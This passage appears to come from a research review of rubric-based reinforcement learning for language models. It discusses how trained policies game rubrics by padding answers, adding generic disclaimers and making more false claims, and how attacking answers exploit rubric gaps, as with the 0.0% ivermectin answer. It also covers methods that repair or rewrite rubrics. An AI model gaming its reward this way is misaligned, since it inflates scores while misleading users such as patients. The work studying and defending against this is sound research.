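| Presence: list of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Presence: style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Presence: safety disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a doctor | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
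| Presence: topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Absence: constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Absence: correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

Presence criteria account for 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria for 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

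Rubric scores rose most for disclaimers, which are also the easiest thing to add because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Judges without a rubric did not rate the answers as any safer. Scores also rose more for topics and lists than for specific facts, which a policy has to know.

Presence criteria can still test substance. An answer meets "Recommends about 150 mEq" only if it gets the dose right, and about half the weight is on specific facts of this kind. But each criterion checks one statement, and very little of the weight depends on whether the rest of the answer is true, relevant or necessary.

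The policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training, and contained more factual claims and more false ones. To see whether these changes went together, Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training and measured how far its answers moved from that prompt's own average. They did this because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would make direct comparisons between prompts misleading. Within prompts, the presence score correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20). The absence score was unrelated to length or the number of claims.

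The presence score was unrelated to the *share* of claims that were false (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more false claims because it made more claims overall, and there is little sign here that rubric training made each claim more likely to be false. The increase still matters, because a patient who reads three false statements instead of one is worse off.

These correlations are weak evidence about cause. Length, claims and rubric scores all rose during training, so they would correlate in this kind of analysis even if none of them affected the others. Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not shown a causal mechanism and suggest experiments that could, such as changing the balance of weights or adding targeted negative criteria.

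The HealthBench results don't settle the question either. Ratings fell less there, and Mahmoud and colleagues regard the smaller changes as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which put 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings never saw them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew only 1.7 times longer, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

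### Whether judges without a rubric are right

The judges' preference for the untrained model is evidence of harm only if they judge well without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask any people to compare the answers. Their instructions also favor shorter answers, because they tell the judge to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with 5 for one or two mistakes and 3 for three or four, so an answer that doubles in length at the same error rate can lose marks. Judge models usually favor longer text, which makes their preference for the short answers more striking, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the instructions.

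*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a check that depends less on a judge's taste. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each prompt, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

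A language model still applied the physicians' criteria. This study also took its medical rubrics from RubricHub, the large collection of model-written rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, so both studies' results might reflect quirks of that collection. The untrained model scored higher partly because it was cautious, and its conservative answers failed most of the requirements specific to each prompt.

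The same researchers asked two judge models to compare trained and untrained answers without any rubric. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, the judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the same pairs, so a verdict without a rubric can depend more on the judge than on the answers. That should lower confidence in any single panel, including the one that rated Mahmoud and colleagues' science runs. On writing tasks, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse is good in medicine, where five judge models from four companies and a set of physicians' criteria all support that conclusion, but it is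 doubtful elsewhere.

The researchers also dispute the cause. They argue that the main fault is adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing the key decision with easy extras. To test this, they kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria combined. When an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to get credit for any, about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria came back. When the judge scored the whole list at once, nearly 40% did. Other changes did little. A judge from a different model family ranked the policies in the same order, and answers 42% shorter scored no better. (Since trained answers were about four times as long as untrained ones, the shortened ones were probably still more than twice as long.)

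The researchers reduced the loss by changing how criteria combine, but most of it remained. Another of their experiments suggests that omissions account for part of the rest. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, which is a measure of the noise.

| Edit | Change in reward |
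|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Because these edits are controlled, they show directly what the reward responds to, which the correlations could not. Deleting the key advice barely lowers the reward because the other criteria make up for it, which is a fault of the weighted sum. Including the needless test does not lower the reward because no criterion penalizes it, so changing how the scores are combined would not help.

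### Why faults are hard to list

A rubric writer can often list what a good answer needs by reading one, but has to imagine what future bad answers might contain. The acidosis question has one safe dose and a handful of reasons for it, while a policy could add any number of wrong, irrelevant or overconfident remarks, most of which would never occur to the physician writing the rubric.

An author could instead write one broad criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". That covers every false claim, but applying it requires medical knowledge. The main reason for putting the dose into the criterion was that a small judge might lack that knowledge.

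Negative criteria make up 13.1% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the science criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Yet a policy trained without them scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as one trained on the full rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of foreseeing a policy's mistakes.

Under GRPO, a pitfall criterion that names the wrong mistake has no effect on training, because every answer avoids the mistake and gets the same score on that criterion. The acidosis pitfall affects training only when some answers recommend the full 780 mEq without a warning and others don't.

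The result could also mean that the test was too insensitive. A small benefit could easily disappear in the 1.3-point noise between similar runs. Three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on presence criteria, so it is poor at detecting padding or stray errors, and the policy trained without pitfall criteria might have produced more of them. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare the two policies' answers without a rubric, which would have been a better test.

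### Attacking a rubric before training

One way to find gaps in a rubric is to try to write a bad answer that scores well. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes such a test on 400 prompts. For each rubric, GPT-4o wrote an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while doing poorly on whatever the rubric left out, then rated the answer's quality from 0 to 10. A high rating implies a fairly complete rubric, because even a deliberate attempt to exploit it produced a decent answer. However, a model that is bad at exploiting rubrics would make any rubric look complete.

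*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding benchmark with 169 impossible tasks. Each task pairs a question with a small set of documents, the only evidence allowed. The question calls for a firm conclusion that the documents don't support, so an honest answer has to explain why they don't. A *certificate*, hidden from the rubric's author, lists the claims that an honest answer may and may not make.

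In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents, with no hint that the question is unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an attacking answer, meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate. Qin and colleagues call the rubric *exploited* if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

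One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote the rubric, which gives 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty and 20 for the answer 0.0%, reasoning that no trials means a probability of zero. The attacker answered 0.0% and got 100 points, while the honest answer that the documents give no basis for a number got 36.

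The ivermectin rubric omits a criterion and also rewards a false inference. It came from taking the question's demands at face value, much as the boric acid rubric's author did with "immulcifiers". It gives points for supplying a number but has no penalty that could outweigh those points when the number has no evidence behind it.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5, 10% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. Newer and larger models generally did better, though Opus 5 was also the attacker and the final checker, which makes its figure harder to interpret. Telling the model writing the rubric to guard against unsupported claims did not close the gap.

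Qin and colleagues also picked out 45 hard tasks on which the attacker had beaten at least two of three reference models. Exploitation rates on these tasks ranged from 36% to 98%, inflated by the way the tasks were chosen. Rubrics written from the certificates were never exploited on the same tasks. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the certificates also determine what counts as a violation, but it does show that sound rubrics are possible for these tasks.

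An attacker that can read the rubric finds its weaknesses more easily than a policy, which receives only a reward and must come across a weakness by chance before GRPO can reinforce it. Ordinary training prompts are also rarely impossible. But the attacker wrote only one answer per rubric, while a policy writes thousands over a training run.

The rates also depend heavily on which model setup checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept one author's 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and the scores fixed, and changed only the model setup that compared answers with the certificates. The share of exploited rubrics was 33.3% with the original setup and 75.6% and 66.7% with two others. Both others flagged all 15 answers that the original had flagged, so the original may have missed violations. However, all three relied on the same certificates, so any mistakes in the certificates could affect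 all three results.

Certificates can also be incomplete. An early one covered whether vitamin D reduces mortality, a question on which the documents were inconclusive. It penalised confident claims that vitamin D works but not equally confident claims that it doesn't. After an answer making the second kind of claim passed, Qin and colleagues rewrote the certificate to penalise overclaiming in both directions.

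## Repairing and rewriting rubrics before and during training

Qin and colleagues could fix their vitamin D certificate because they had seen a bad answer pass it. Training produces many such answers, since a policy that finds a gap in a rubric will keep using it. Some methods therefore rewrite rubrics during training, using the policy's latest answers. Others try to provoke bad answers and fix the rubric before training starts.

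### New criteria at every step

Rezaei and colleagues call their method OnlineRubrics. It keeps a prompt's original rubric and adds temporary criteria each time the prompt comes up in training:

1. The current policy answers the prompt, and so does a *control policy*, which is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A separate model, o3-mini, reads eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from either policy, along with the existing rubric. For each pair, it lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
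3. Another call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the policy's answers against the old and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy. The next time the prompt comes up, the list of new criteria starts empty again.

The instructions tell o3-mini to look for reward hacking, including sudden changes of language that might confuse the judge. It must base each new criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. This should keep it from inventing requirements, but it also rules out criteria for points both answers miss, as would happen if neither answer to the acidosis question warned about overcorrection.

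New weights must be positive, so o3-mini has to word a fault as something to avoid, as in "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". Such criteria could counter the padding that most rubrics encourage. However, when Rezaei and colleagues had a model sort the rubric changes by theme, only 7.7% fell under the theme of gaming the rubric.

For the glyoxal prompt, o3-mini added 13 criteria worth 43 points to the expert's 51 positive points. The new criterion worth the most points rewards a chemically plausible pathway, which is a sensible addition. But four others largely repeat the expert's criteria on using glyoxal, hazards, alternative routes and chemical names, although o3-mini had instructions to add only what was missing. Others reward reaction monitoring, purification and advice on scaling up, although the user had asked only for an economical plan and its hazards.

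Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes through their human-written general or expert sets. The rubric scores below come from held-out prompts whose rubrics contain no new criteria, so the policy gets no credit there for satisfying o3-mini. All figures are percentages:

| Training reward | General rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond |
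|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics + RLCF's universal requirement | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics + criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
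| OnlineRubrics, initial policy as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The gain of up to 8% over static rubrics reported in the abstract is in percentage points and comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Correcting for length shrinks that gain to 2.4 points, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The gains on the held-out rubrics and GPQA-Diamond are about two points.

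Rezaei and colleagues argue that a model finds useful criteria more easily by comparing two answers than by reading one. On the held-out rubrics, training with criteria from single answers worked almost as well as training with criteria from comparisons. It did worse on the other benchmarks, and on GPQA-Diamond the resulting policy scored below the starting model. However, the single answers came from the initial policy, whereas o3-mini compared answers from the current one, so the advantage might come from using current answers rather than from comparing them.

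Rezaei and colleagues tested two control policies, the initial policy and the policy from the previous training step. The previous-step control scored higher on seven of the nine measures they report, always by a point or less. The initial-policy control was clearly better on one, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the expert policy's answers to the starting model's (61.0% against 56.5%). The choice of control should matter more than this, because a comparison with the initial policy shows what training has changed, including any new bad habit. Two consecutive versions of the policy are nearly identical, so comparing them would miss any habit they share, and most differences between their answers would be chance. If the two controls really are equivalent, the new criteria probably help mainly by separating answers that the old rubric scored alike, and less by catching new bad habits.

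### Rubrics built from search results

A *deep research* agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. A model that writes rubrics from memory may lack the latest evidence it needs to write criteria that check the report's facts. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives the rubric writer search results to work from.

Before training, a program searches the web for the question, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial set of criteria from the documents it finds. These criteria stay in use throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a prompt, the material the policy retrieved, and the current rubric. It adds positive criteria for strengths and newly discovered facts, and negative criteria for bad behaviors, such as copying retrieved text word for word so that every citation matches its source.

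To limit the rubric's size, Shao and colleagues remove added criteria on which all the answers score the same. From the rest, they keep a fixed number whose scores have the highest standard deviations. Removing a criterion with no variation does no harm until the policy's answers start to differ on it. GPT-4.1 then has to identify the difference and write the criterion again.

A less obvious weakness of the ranking is that it could keep badly worded criteria and discard clear ones. The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, so the standard deviation is largest when half the answers get 0 and half get 1. That happens when only half the answers meet a clear criterion, but also when a criterion is vague and the judge guesses.

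Training combines the rubric score with three other rewards, for correct formatting, use of search, and citations that support the claims. Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without the citation reward and got similar results, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the rubrics.

The policy, DR Tulu-8B, started from Qwen3-8B. It was first trained to imitate about 16,000 examples from GPT-5, most of them search sessions ending in an answer, and then trained with GRPO on about 9,000 long-form prompts. About 4,000 of these prompts came from *Rubrics as Rewards* and initially used that paper's rubrics. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on 16 GPUs.

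| System | Scientific literature (SQAv2) | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B, open) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
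| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

DR Tulu's 15.6-point lead over Tongyi comes largely from SQAv2, which grades citations. Tongyi doesn't produce any and scores zero on that part. On the other three benchmarks, the lead is between 4.8 and 9 points. SQAv2 also accounts for DR Tulu's small lead over OpenAI's system, which is ahead on the other three benchmarks, though its scores on two of them come from samples of 100 questions. The price difference is much clearer, at about $1.80 per question on SQAv2 for OpenAI's system and about a fifth of a cent for DR Tulu.

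Most of these scores come from rubrics, so questions with short, checkable answers are a useful second test. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average accuracy on three sets of such questions from 58.0% to 61.3%, even though the training included no prompts of this type. On 47 questions that medical experts wrote about disease-causing gene variants, DR Tulu found fewer of the expected facts than systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but was competitive on evidence quality.

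Most of DR Tulu's improvement from reinforcement learning doesn't depend on changing the rubrics during training. Reinforcement learning added 11.7 points over the four benchmarks. When Shao and colleagues kept only the initial search-based criteria, the average over three benchmarks was at most two points lower. The gap widened as training went on, which fits the idea that a fixed rubric becomes less useful over time.

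They also compared fixed rubrics from different sources, starting from an earlier checkpoint and training for 500 steps. The checkpoint averaged 54.7. Training raised that to 56.7 with search-based rubrics, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and 54.8 with one general rubric for all prompts. Nearly all the gain came from SQAv2. Even with search-based rubrics, the ResearchQA score fell from 68.6 to 66.9, perhaps because these runs used only questions about scientific literature.

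In another test, Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, replaced GPT-4.1 as the rubric author and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points over the imitation stage, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Shao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a stronger model. That may be true for 1,000 steps, but a weak judge harms training most in the later steps.

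### Attacking a rubric and repairing it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a rubric updated during training adapts only to behavior the policy has already shown, which GRPO may have reinforced by then. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for gaps in the rubric before training by having a model act as a policy that exploits it.

The initial rubric is based only on the prompt. In each round, an attacker writes a complete answer that is meant to meet every criterion but still fail the user, and states what is wrong with it. The attack succeeds only if a judge gives the answer full marks and a quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the stated fault is present and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the sound criteria are intact. The process ends after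 seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gives the better of two answers the higher score, with half credit for ties. Over nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written from the prompt alone scored 70.1% and RubricArmor's scored 77.1%. The method in *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang and colleagues, refines rubrics by comparing strong answers and scored 74.0%.

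The attacker has to write actual answers with deliberate faults. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. The average rubric hardly grew during repair (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain comes from better criteria rather than more of them.

More than half of the prompts stopped early, after three rounds without an accepted change, and costs levelled off after the third round. The attacker probably never beat the first rubric on many of these prompts. Those rubrics may be sound, or the attacker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with little reasoning, may have been too weak to find their gaps. Testing the finished rubrics with a stronger attacker, as Qin and colleagues did in *ImpossibleRubrics*, would help show which explanation is right.

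### Making each criterion earn its place

RubricArmor repairs omissions in rubrics. Rubrics can also contain criteria that reward unnecessary additions, so in *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test every criterion before accepting it. The same researcher led both studies.

They first show that a model can't reliably spot a bad criterion by reading it. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked a model which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the original 72%, 40% and 38% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 36%, 15% and 34% of the time. Five of the six results are worse than guessing. When the models instead compared answers written to fit each rubric, they chose correctly between 65% and 91% of the time. This casts some doubt on RubricArmor's reviewing model, which approves revisions by reading them.

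The case for comparing answers rests on a small theorem. Let $\pi$ be the starting policy and $S_r$ the set of answers that meet every criterion in rubric $r$. Suppose training produces a policy $q$ that always meets the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to $\pi$, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For any policy that only gives answers in $S_r$,

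$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid S_r)\big) - \log \pi(S_r)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ equals $\pi(\cdot \mid S_r)$. The trained policy therefore gives only the starting policy's answers that meet the rubric, in the same relative proportions. A developer could then predict a rubric's effect without training by checking the quality of those answers.

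In the theorem, a trick that is rare among the starting policy's acceptable answers stays rare, but in real training GRPO can make it common if the judge rewards it. The practical test is also looser than the theorem, because the answers come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not from the policy that will be trained.

The procedure starts with an empty rubric. A model proposes a criterion, or splits an existing one, and each proposal must pass two tests:

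- A model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only the new one. A judge must prefer the unedited answer.
- A model writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion and meets the others, then edits it to meet the new one. A judge must prefer the edited answer.

The second test catches criteria that only seem useful. In the paper's example, the user asks which of four numbers is prime, and the criterion requires checking the options in at least two steps. Editing a good answer to break this rule removes its whole explanation, so the criterion passes the first test. But an answer that explains the choice in one step is just as good as one that splits the same explanation in two, so the criterion fails the second test.

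Meeting a criterion usually means adding text, so a judge that favors longer answers would let unnecessary criteria through even with this method. Still, of the methods in this section, this one most directly addresses rubrics that reward padding.

Each of the two studies compares its method with the same baselines but not with the other study's method. The table gives preference accuracy over the nine sets, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on each kind of rubric:

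| Study | Measure | Prompt-only rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Preference accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| RubricArmor | AlpacaEval after training (%) | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | Preference accuracy (%) | 71.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | AlpacaEval after training (%) | 31.9 | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Before training, the model's win rate was about 29% in both studies. Each team trained three small policies on prompts from real users' conversations and reported five results for each policy. Each team's new method came first on 13 of its 15 results.

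Many of the margins are small. RubricArmor leads *Chasing the Tail* by 0.4 to 0.8 points on BiGGen-Bench, a test of varied writing and reasoning tasks. Untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.2 on that benchmark in one study and 64.2 in the other, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The larger gains on AlpacaEval are more convincing. RubricArmor's policies also had the best average on the hardest HealthBench conversations, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training.

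Preference accuracy is less informative about open-ended tasks than it seems. JudgeBench supplies four of the nine sets, and its pairs differ in whether the answer is correct. A model that solves the problem first can write the solution into a criterion, and the rubric will then pick the right answer. The first draft can therefore matter more than the repairs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the rubric writer and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, prompt-only rubrics scored 83.5% on JudgeBench in the RubricArmor study and 67.3% in the other study. That 16-point gap exceeds the gain from either method with this writer (4.0 and 11.5 points). The teams probably used different instructions or let the model reason for different lengths of time. On Chat-Hard, a set of difficult conversational pairs, each method gained about four points in its main test.

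### Changing the scoring as well as the criteria

A better criterion may not help if the scoring rule gives it little effect on the final score. Suppose a developer adds a criterion against invented statistics because a policy has started producing them. If the judge gives one overall mark, an otherwise polished answer may still score highly, while a fixed penalty would lower its score every time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered part of a policy's lost quality by changing only how the criteria are combined. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let both the criteria and the scoring rules change during training.

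The whole reward is a graph. Some nodes hold criteria and a way of scoring them, such as a graded mark, a checklist or a deduction for a particular fault. Other nodes combine the results into one number. Every five training steps, a designer model reads recent answers and a record of how each node scored them. It looks for reward hacking, answers the criteria don't cover, and scores too close together to separate good answers from bad. Scores may bunch up because the criteria are too general or because the judge is giving nearly everything a high mark, and the two faults need different repairs.

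The designer then proposes several changes. A replay step scores the same stored answers with the current reward and each proposed version. EvoRS adopts a change only if it corrects the fault without disturbing the scores of sound answers or making answers to the same prompt harder to distinguish.

Li and colleagues trained policies for writing and role-play with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. They compared EvoRS with fixed rubrics, including RaR's, and with methods that adapt criteria during training, including DR Tulu's. EvoRS scored highest with all three evaluation judges and improved on the starting policy by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play. They also report that EvoRS led to less reward hacking than the earlier methods, and that even a comprehensive reward became unreliable when kept fixed.

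### What rewriting puts at risk

When a rubric changes during training, the policy's answers influence the criteria that score them. In OnlineRubrics, o3-mini may favor a cost table in one answer to the glyoxal prompt and write a criterion that rewards it, so the answer earns points for the table in the same step. The preferences of o3-mini then enter the reward, much as a preference model's would, although a developer can read the criterion. The human criteria remain, so the policy can't simply make the rubric easy, but GRPO would reinforce any habit that tends to lead o3-mini to write favorable criteria.

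Rezaei and colleagues did not directly test whether the policy steers its criteria toward worse answers. Their closest evidence comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared answers without seeing a rubric. On general prompts, it preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time with OnlineRubrics and 62% with human rubrics alone. Such steering should have lowered the OnlineRubrics figure. However, Gemini was instructed to consider depth and level of detail, which may favor the fuller answers that extra criteria encourage. EvoRS comes closer to a direct test. Li and colleagues measured reward hacking during training, and the methods that did worse than theirs include one that draws new criteria from the policy's answers.

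Changing the rubric also makes scores from different stages of training hard to compare. This doesn't disturb GRPO, which compares answers only within a group, but it makes training harder to monitor. If the average reward drops from 0.7 to 0.6 after new criteria are added, the answers may have become worse or the rubric stricter. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate would be harder to use as well, since it requires checking the same criteria at successive points in training.

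A developer can get around this by keeping either the test rubrics or the answers fixed. Rezaei and colleagues tested the policy ten times per pass on held-out prompts whose human rubrics never changed. The replay step in EvoRS holds the answers fixed while the reward changes.

Rewriting rubrics also adds model calls. OnlineRubrics needs at least nine extra calls per prompt at each step, eight to compare pairs and one to merge duplicates, on top of the sixteen that judge the answers. Three passes through the expert set of 1,864 prompts come to about 50,000 extra calls, and the control policy has to write its answers too. Rezaei and colleagues don't report the cost.

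Repairing a rubric before training happens only once but doesn't necessarily take fewer model calls than rewriting it during training. A successful round of RubricArmor takes at least six calls (to attack, grade, confirm the fault, repair, grade again and review), so a prompt that uses all seven rounds can need more than 40. *Rubrics on Trial* takes at least seven calls per round for up to ten rounds, not counting the checks that each answer meets the right criteria. OnlineRubrics, which rewrites rubrics during training, makes about 27 extra calls per prompt over three passes. Repair before training is most worthwhile when a developer reuses the rubrics, and RubricArmor and *Rubrics on Trial* both trained three policies on each set. Rubric Dropout, which hides some of a fixed rubric's criteria at each step, avoids these calls.

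## Getting more from a fixed rubric

A developer can also keep the written criteria fixed and change how training uses them. Some methods vary which criteria count at each step, or how much each counts. Others train a better judge or hold every answer to a few general rules. These methods can't supply a fact the rubric's author left out, but most add little to the cost of training.

### Hiding some of the criteria

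Large sets of model-written rubrics repeat generic criteria, such as "well-organized", across many prompts. A policy can learn to meet this criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Because the rubrics never change, training keeps reinforcing the habit.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by ignoring a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every step. The reward becomes

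$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $c_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. At least three criteria always count. The judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method needs no extra judging.

All answers to a prompt have to be graded on the same selection of criteria. Suppose two identical answers to the acidosis question meet every criterion except the safe dose. If one is graded on a selection that leaves out the dose, it earns 1. If the other is graded on the dose (5 points), the written calculation (3) and the patient's values (3), it earns 6/11, or 0.55. GRPO would then favor the first answer even though the two are identical. With a shared selection, the denominator is the same for the whole group, so GRPO's standardisation cancels it.

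Dropout mostly adds noise. Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, an answer's average advantage is simply $1-f$ times its usual one. The variance around that average is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's mean verdict. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 5 points and $f$ is 0.5. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If it comes equally from five criteria, the figure is 1.1. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow a trick that wins a single criterion more than a general improvement.

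Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism. The same noise would slow a policy that is learning an essential point, such as the safe dose. They suggest exempting criteria that must never be dropped, but did not test this.

### How much dropout helped

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the policy's answers to test prompts with different rubrics. The medical test used the hardest 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the science test used 368 ResearchQA questions.

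Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its training score on the same test rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, well after the peak:

| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
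|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain from dropout is 7 points, for the largest policy on science tasks. Even there, dropout reduced the decline in the reference score but did not prevent it. The score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. The gap between the runs lasted through two full passes over the data.

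The peaks were close in that science comparison (67.5%, 69.4% and 69.8%), so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. It mainly protects against training for too long. Knowing when to stop requires an expensive judge or a warning sign such as the self-internalization gap.

The medical gains are less certain. Nearly every figure comes from one training run, but Yang, Guo and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The first run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the second scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. This 3-point difference between runs with the same settings is as large as any medical gain in the table. Scores at 8 billion parameters also varied with the dropout rate, with 28.7 at 20%, 28.5 at 40% and 27.7 at 60%.

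In science, the gains from dropout came mostly from criteria that require analysis. At step 600, 50% dropout raised the share of comparison criteria that the larger policy met from 41.9% to 55.9%, but raised its score on criteria that ask for examples only from 59.5% to 63.4%. Late in training, the policy without dropout wrote mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all its science answers ran to the maximum length. Policies trained with dropout kept more variety.

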